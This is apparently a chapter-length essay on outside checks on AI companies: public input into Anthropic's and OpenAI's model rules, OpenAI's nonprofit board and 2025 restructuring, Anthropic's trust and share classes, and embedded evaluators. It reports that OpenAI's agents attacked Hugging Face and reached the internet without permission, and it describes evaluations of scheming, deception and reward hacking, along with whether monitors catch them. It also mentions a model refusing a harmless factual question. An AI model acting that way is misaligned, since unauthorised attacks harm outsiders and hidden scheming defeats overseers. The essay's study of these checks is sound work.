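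The team chose among the remaining statements using software that sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. One group was nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so a statement could pass only if more than 72 per cent of each group agreed with it. A statement that 98 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agreed with would score about 0.59 and fail, even though about 85 per cent of all participants supported it.

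*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is unfair to the scoring method, which gave the smaller group real protection, but the worry is reasonable for minorities that the software didn't identify. If 5 per cent of each group rejected a statement because it would harm them, and everybody else agreed with it, the statement would easily pass with a score of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

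Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until it also had 95, partly because a list of a different length might have disrupted the training. The median score was 0.70, which was below the cut-off, so more than half of the statements were left out. Some of these had divided people sharply, and the lowest score was 0.04. Others had broad support and were left out only because the list was full.

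The team merged similar statements, so an idea that many people had submitted counted once. It then reworded the statements as instructions, changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". Finally, it trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test for social bias. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model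 refused to answer.

On political questions, the public model's answers were slightly less like those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The team thinks this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the rules may still reflect what the Americans who helped write them wanted, since people with strong political views can want an assistant that keeps out of politics.

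The team had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The participants had voted on each statement separately, and the team left the model to settle conflicts between statements. People can agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind without deciding what it should tell a bad singer. This resembles the problem of the three assessors, whose majority opinions on separate questions were inconsistent.

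Anthropic made the final decision about how to use the public's constitution. The model trained on it was for research, but Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic later used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model it released.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had run pilot studies on the document with about 1,000 people by February 2025. In August, OpenAI published *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

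OpenAI chose requests for which the best answer might be a matter of opinion. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings, but did not propose rules or vote on them. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

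The figure of 80 per cent may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI says that the model doing the ranking had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. Some of the agreement could come from that training. The Model Spec is also vague in places, so a different AI model could have applied it differently and agreed with people more or less often.

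OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, some written by a researcher and some by an AI model. Staff reviewed the drafts and adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI used no fixed cut-off, and proposals that affected the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among participants for later research. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant.

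OpenAI had a fair reason for not simply following the participants' preferences. The participants had compared answers without weighing one principle against another, so someone who ranked an erotic story highly might not have thought about children's safety. A political message that seems harmless in one conversation could also become a tool for mass persuasion if the model wrote millions like it. But OpenAI could have explained these risks to the participants and asked them again, instead of having only its own staff weigh the risks.

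Both companies published their participants' responses, so outsiders can recalculate the scores in Anthropic's experiment and see what a different cut-off would have included. They cannot recheck OpenAI's internal review this way, because it did not follow a formula.

### From advice to binding decisions

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much power a company or other authority has handed over to a public process.

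| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone | Most decisions at AI companies |
| 1 | Advises the company when the company asks | Collective Constitutional AI |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance | A public panel's rules on AI persuasion |
| 3 | Makes decisions that the company can't veto | The same panel with no veto over it |
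| 4 | Does so automatically in certain circumstances | A panel that meets before every release |
| 5 | Also controls when and how the public decides | A panel that can change its own procedures |

The examples at levels 2 to 5 are imaginary. Ovadya and colleagues don't rate OpenAI's survey, but it belongs at level 1, because OpenAI chose which proposals to accept. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this kind of work a public feedback mechanism, which seems accurate. Neither exercise was an outside check, because the participants had no power to inspect, delay or block anything.

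A high level doesn't guarantee that a process is democratic. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company, but the board wasn't designed to represent the public. They therefore assess separately whether the people deciding are representative, well informed and given time to deliberate. They warn that giving a poor process binding power can be worse than letting it only advise.

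Ovadya and colleagues defend these early experiments as an improvement on companies deciding alone. Companies and the organisations that run public panels need practice before they can manage anything more ambitious. A company can also consult people faster than a parliament can pass a law, and can include people in several countries. Huang and colleagues add that people may accept rules they dislike if they think the procedure was fair.

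The experiments also found much agreement. For a typical statement in Anthropic's experiment, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points. This is evidence against the view that the public is too divided to be worth asking. However, it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful, and people who agree on that may still disagree about whether the wedding joke is respectful. OpenAI's participants judged particular answers, which is a harder test of agreement. Their disagreements with the Model Spec were concentrated on politics and sex, where people might be expected to differ.

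Critics can reply that a company keeps control if it picks the question, the sample and the rule for counting votes. Both exercises partly support this. Anthropic asked only Americans, although people elsewhere use its models, and the length of its own constitution determined how many of the public's ideas it used. OpenAI chose every request its participants saw. Both companies asked how a model should talk to its users, but not about the decisions that matter most to people who never use the product: whether to train a more capable model, how long to test it, and whether to release one that can break into computers.

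Making the results binding would answer only part of this criticism. At level 3 the company still decides which questions to refer to the public. It loses control of the timing at level 4, and of the procedure only at level 5. Somebody also has to choose the first procedure, and any choice will favour some people over others. But a public body could pick the sample and set the questions instead of the company, much as a court doesn't let the defendant select the jury.

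Ovadya and colleagues also tell companies that democratic processes cost much less than reacting to regulation or being broken up under competition law. They may be right, but a critic could warn that a level 1 survey is cheap partly because the company gives up no power, and that it would do harm if a government took it as a reason not to impose a stronger check. Several of the paper's contributors, including its lead author, work for a foundation that develops the Democracy Levels, so they have some incentive to be optimistic. To their credit, they want people to use the scale to expose companies that overstate how democratic they are.

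Anthropic could have reached level 2 fairly easily. It had already fixed its criteria for removing statements in advance, and it would have needed to do the same for merging, rewording and rejecting them, and to promise to use the result. That promise would have been difficult to enforce, because the 1,002 participants had no further role after voting and no power to hold Anthropic to it. A public process that is meant to bind a company needs somebody with lasting power over the company's leaders, such as a regulator, a court or the company's own board.

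## OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to create a board that would restrain the company for the sake of humanity. An ordinary company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, but shareholders elect them, so they mostly use this power for shareholders. OpenAI put a charity in charge of its business, and Anthropic gave trustees who own no shares in the company the right to choose most of its directors. Both companies wanted people with knowledge and good judgement rather than representatives of the public, so these are expert checks. They work as outside checks only if they can act when the company's leaders object, as OpenAI's board tried to do in 2023.

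### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control, and its directors had a legal duty to the charity's purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

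On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. No investor could vote to reverse the decision, but it lasted only five days.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares to investors, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have fallen through without Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. It already ran OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and some considered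 suing. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the employees' letter. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The directors could remove the chief executive, which is the strongest power a check can have, but they couldn't make the removal last. Most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The regulator at Edenville had a similar problem when it revoked the owner's licence but the owner kept the dam.

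The board might have done better if it had explained its decision. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Employees heard none of this while they were deciding whom to support. If a board can remove someone but can't persuade others that it had good reasons, its decision may be reversed.

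The dismissal may also have been a mistake. The employees knew Altman better than outsiders did, and nearly all of them wanted him back. A law firm that later reviewed the case for OpenAI's new board found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that the cause was a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check these findings. The employees' support for Altman isn't good evidence of what was best for humanity either, because they had a lot to lose and no duty to anyone outside the company.

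### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. The business would become a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Former employees, several charities and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a rival, objected.

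The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had more influence than any of these critics. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court, and the board was proposing to give up a charity's control of the company. Both offices persuaded the board to keep that control, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

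OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26 per cent of the company, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. OpenAI also removed the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
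- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

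The committee's power to stop a release is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because few employees would resign over a model coming out a month late. But when the restructuring finished, Altman and nearly all of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so the power to remove the company's directors was held mostly by those same directors. The fifth condition improved this only slightly.

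Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) points out that the committee's decisions are not public, and that it did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to its chatbot, although former employees and others had urged caution. The committee may have had good reasons for allowing this, but people outside OpenAI can't check what they were.

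### Anthropic's trustees

Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and designed a different structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that in 2023 the company created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to a trust with five trustees. These shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect and remove some directors at first, and a majority within four years.

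Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, which Anthropic says they do "in consultation with the company". Anthropic also says that new trustees hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time and service. James Mill wanted short terms so that representatives would soon have to face the voters again, but when an Anthropic trustee's term ends, only the other trustees vote on who fills the seat.

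Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, whose experience Anthropic says includes the National Security Council and the State Department, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This is a fair description of the later appointments, but the trustees' main job is to choose directors and judge whether those directors are doing their work, which doesn't require knowing how to train a model. Someone who has made unpopular decisions at a central bank may be well suited to it. However, Anthropic gave the trustees their aims, whereas a central bank gets its aims from a legislature that can change them.

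The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, even this might not have worked. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes a board with seven seats:

| Who elected them | Seats | Directors |
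|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, and one empty seat |
| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

The empty seat had belonged to Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. Without him, the trust's directors had only three of the six votes, and the chief executive could usually break a tie. He might not have been allowed to break a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would have defeated the motion anyway. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but they had not done so five months later. They may have been looking carefully for the right person, or may have seen no conflict that made it urgent.

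### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called its trust an experiment and from the beginning included "failsafe" rules that let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, confirmed this. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the figures, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that without them outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that shareholders disliked. In October 2026 the trust agreement was still not public, according to loops. The company's certificate of incorporation had no rule for overriding the trust, so loops concluded that any such rule must be in the agreement.

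Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file beforehand, describes a new division of votes. The trust still elects and removes a majority of the directors, but its shares give it no vote on other matters that go to shareholders. A single Class F share, held by a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on those matters and in electing the remaining directors.

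Any four of the seven can decide how to vote this share (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). The seven together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026), in nearly equal holdings (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). So four people who own about 6 per cent of the company can outvote all other ordinary shareholders.

This protects the trustees from outside investors. Even a fund that bought every share on the market couldn't vote to abolish the trust against the founders' wishes. But it also gives Anthropic's leaders the largest say in whether the trust survives. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders received their own class of shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

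If he is right, Anthropic has given a formal vote to the same kind of alliance of leaders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might still take the trustees' side, since many of them joined because they worried about AI. But they own shares too, and they work for the founders. A trustee thinking of acting against the founders has to consider first how the employees would vote.

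The trust's formal position may grow stronger over time. When most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a buyer to replace the directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But that may be many years away, and Anthropic says powerful AI could arrive much sooner.

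For now, the founders also have a role in choosing directors. The trust is meant to make the board more independent, but its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement to have independent directors on the committee that nominates new ones. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which makes the committee less independent.

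The listing also lets everybody see within hours what caution costs shareholders. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost them about $130 billion. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens but does not remove their personal reason to protect the share price. Each held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, a fifth of which is about $4 billion.

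### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has less power than either of these bodies and uses it more openly. The Just Security article, by a founding member of the Oversight Board, explains that the board's rulings on particular posts bind Meta but its policy recommendations do not. In one case, Meta took down a video by the Taiwanese authorities that warned people about scams, then restored it after the board overruled the removal. But when Meta decided to cut back moderation generally, the same member could only protest.

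Meta chose many of the first members, although the board now recruits its own. The author says that relying on Meta for all its money has not compromised the board's independence, but she also calls this reliance a weakness and proposes a public fund that the whole industry would pay into. This is a member's view of her own board, but she is right that publishing its rulings and tracking what Meta does about its advice gives outsiders something to judge. The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic give outsiders much less to judge.

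| Power | OpenAI's foundation | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Most of its directors also run the company's board | Gets advance notice of some major changes | Gets information on the posts it reviews |
| Publish | Keeps safety decisions private | Has no duty to file public reports | Publishes rulings and tracks Meta's response |
| Delay or block | Its committee can stop a release | Only through directors it elects | Can reverse a decision on a post, but not a policy |
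| Penalise | Through the company's board, for example by cutting pay | Only through directors it elects | No |
| Remove | Can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | Can remove the directors it elects, who can dismiss the chief executive if they have the votes | No |

The foundation and the trust formally have far more power than the Oversight Board. But Meta has obeyed the Oversight Board's rulings on posts many times, while OpenAI's old board had to reverse its one major decision within a week, and Anthropic's trustees are not known to have overruled the company's leaders. Meta can easily obey because one video matters very little to it. A company's obedience in small cases is weak evidence of what it would do if a check blocked its most profitable product.

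### A duty to everybody

If a trustee mismanages a child's money, somebody can sue on the child's behalf. Burke thought that anyone who holds power for the good of others should likewise have to answer for how they use it, but when the duty is to all humanity, it is unclear who can demand an answer. A member of the public generally can't sue OpenAI's foundation for failing humanity, because enforcing a charity's purpose is the attorney general's job. If the attorney general is busy, or wants the company to stay in the state, nobody else is likely to enforce it.

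The public has even less power over public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue to make the directors balance these interests, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed on an exchange, $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. Similarly, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic and its shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but people outside the company cannot.

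At the price on the first day of trading, 2 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $26 billion. The listing reduced the holding needed for a lawsuit from that amount to $2 million. A well-funded charity could buy that many shares and sue on behalf of people outside the company. But investors who think the directors care too much about humanity and too little about profits can sue in the same way, and there are many more of them.

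Anyone who does sue will find it hard to win. Directors have met their duty to balance interests if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgement would approve. A director facing the release board's choice could vote to release the model, audit it first or hold it back, and reasonable people could think any of the three was for the benefit of humanity. The duty would rule out a release that everybody thinks disastrous, but it provides no way to rank the options that people disagree about.

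On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission. This usefully excludes shareholders' interests, but it doesn't tell the directors how to weigh a sick person who would gain from a faster release against a household that would bear more of the risk. In the 2023 dispute, the board and the employees read the same mission very differently. The employees' letter complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". The employees thought the mission depended on the company. A court would have struggled to decide which side had misunderstood the words "all of humanity".

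A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. For example, the directors could promise not to release a model until a named body had tested it, and to publish the result. Anyone could see whether they had kept that promise, although somebody would still have to decide what the tests should measure and who could sue.

### The case for internal checks, and who designs them

Anthropic's main defence of its trust starts from the harm the company could do to outsiders, who have no contract with it. In other industries, laws usually deal with such harm, but Anthropic says AI has moved too fast for the law to keep up. A trust can start work before a legislature agrees on a law. It can also act on information that a regulator might not get for months, because the directors it elects see the company's plans before they are carried out.

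Such a structure can also permit directors to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave La Nación the example of Twitter's sale. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public as well. This is an advantage, although the structure doesn't require directors to put the public first.

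Companies without such a structure seem to have very little in its place. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18 per cent overall. Eight companies scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, three scored 25 per cent for mentioning something similar, and Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many of the policies were unclear about who had the final decision or a veto.

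These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company could be more or less careful than its score suggests. A risk officer is a much weaker safeguard than an outside check, because she works for the people she restrains. At Anthropic, which had by far the best score, two co-founders had held the job, first Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Just Security quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may have been right that stopping alone would achieve little, but Anthropic could weaken the promise because it had made it only to itself. Its policy requires the board to consult the trust about such changes, but the public doesn't know what the trustees said.

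The controller wrote the rules of each body described here, chose at least some of its first members and paid for its work. This need not be dishonest. If Anthropic had made its trust impossible to change, five people who choose their own successors would have had permanent power over one of the most important companies in the world, with nobody to correct them. James Mill would have expected them to abuse that power eventually. So somebody should be able to change the trust, but at Anthropic the people with the most say over changes are the people the trust is supposed to restrain.

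Instead, a court or a public official could have to approve any change the company proposed to the trustees' powers. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general provides part of this check, since OpenAI has to warn them before it changes its governance, and they have already shown that they can get it to change its plans. They had that influence only because OpenAI began as a charity. Nobody had the same influence over Anthropic when it rewrote its voting rules for the listing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American share sales, had to see the prospectus first, but its job was to make sure that the trust was described accurately to investors. It had no authority to ask whether the trust was strong enough to protect anyone else.

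## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Trustees, regulators and the public need to know what a company's AI models can do, but they mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access meant to approach an employee's. They are an expert check with no power to delay or block anything, though they can see a good deal and publish much of what they conclude.

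### From pledges to contracts

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. But a test shortly before release comes too late to catch what a model does during training or internal use, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Altman matched the pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR later held him to that promise in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Ten days after the pledges, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors. One gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it, according to Constantin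 (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay makes sense when a finding would help attackers, but less sense when the finding is that the company ignored its own alarms.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that came with no new regulation. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This last promise is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring someone to read documents for a week.

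Meanwhile, the companies were negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI had said much the same. But Reuters reported that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Two anonymous sources said the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

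Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. These replies don't contradict the report much, since a company that can remove secrets still has a lot of control if it decides what counts as secret.

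### Anthropic's terms

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also helps to sell Anthropic's products. In a deal that Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, it would harm its own colleagues' business. NPR notes that the companies' press releases did not mention this conflict. According to a report that Stan links to, Anthropic is also paying Faculty and admitted in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

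The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic explains that Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six have learned.

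METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. If METR found that a certain phrase gets Claude to ignore a safeguard, Anthropic could probably make METR remove the phrase, since criminals could use it. If Anthropic also removed the fact that the safeguard had failed, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had cut too much, but not what it had cut.

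Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, and only METR is in this tier. For now, Faculty also has more limited access and publication rights than METR. So when Anthropic says an outside evaluator has reviewed its work, readers need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

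### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and will ask whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it wants to know how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
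- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and OpenAI intends to have it test the company's monitoring systems too.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because an assessor whose main audience is the company's own engineers is more like a consultant than an outside check, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

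Apollo has published its conditions in the most detail, so they make the best comparison with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, but OpenAI can withhold things because of technical problems, security or intellectual property |
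| Whom they talk to | Staff, who may treat them as colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others only after telling OpenAI |
| What they publish | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices, without needing approval | Two reports, with limits on what they can use from conversations |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
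| Comment on redactions | Can say whether they were justified | Can say how they affect the conclusions |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |

Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

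Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team saw agents reach the internet without permission and that nobody acted on it. Something close to this happened at OpenAI before the July attack. If the records support her account, Apollo can publish it. If they don't, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and readers will learn only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something. If OpenAI hasn't approved her as a contact, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. An engineer who fears for her job may not approach Apollo at all.

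OpenAI has some reason for such a rule, since an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published rumour is hard to correct. But Apollo could deal with this by checking what it hears and giving OpenAI a chance to reply, as journalists do, without letting OpenAI decide whom Apollo can speak to freely.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers said these terms fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

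Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, and that the assessors' terms differ widely. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but OpenAI itself has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

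OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees it hasn't already approved, and that they have a way to get OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

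The assessors' access sounds valuable, particularly the records of training runs, which outsiders have rarely seen. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between the contracts and Altman's promise. OpenAI could have given an outsider a Slack account without a standard, and Anthropic had put six outsiders on terms close to an employee's a month earlier. OpenAI says the pilot supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz accepts that this may be true but worries that OpenAI is retreating to those weaker commitments, since its announcement didn't mention Altman's promise.

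He also says people should be pleased the pilot is happening at all, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. No law required it, but OpenAI was under a lot of pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but the assessors might be able to help establish whether it is true if OpenAI lets them see enough.

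### Bargaining power

METR doesn't accept payment for assessing companies' risks, but it does accept free access to models and credits for running them. NPR quotes METR as admitting that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

Companies also decide how much time evaluators get. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to test it in five business days. Such work often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and then got only four days. The public knows this because the standard required SecureBio to disclose it, but the standard could not require OpenAI to delay the release.

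Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators could gain some by agreeing that none of them will accept less than the standard requires. But a company could then hire a firm outside the agreement, and a consultancy that earns most of its money elsewhere might take the work. Kokotajlo thinks a law should require outside evaluations and say how thorough they must be.

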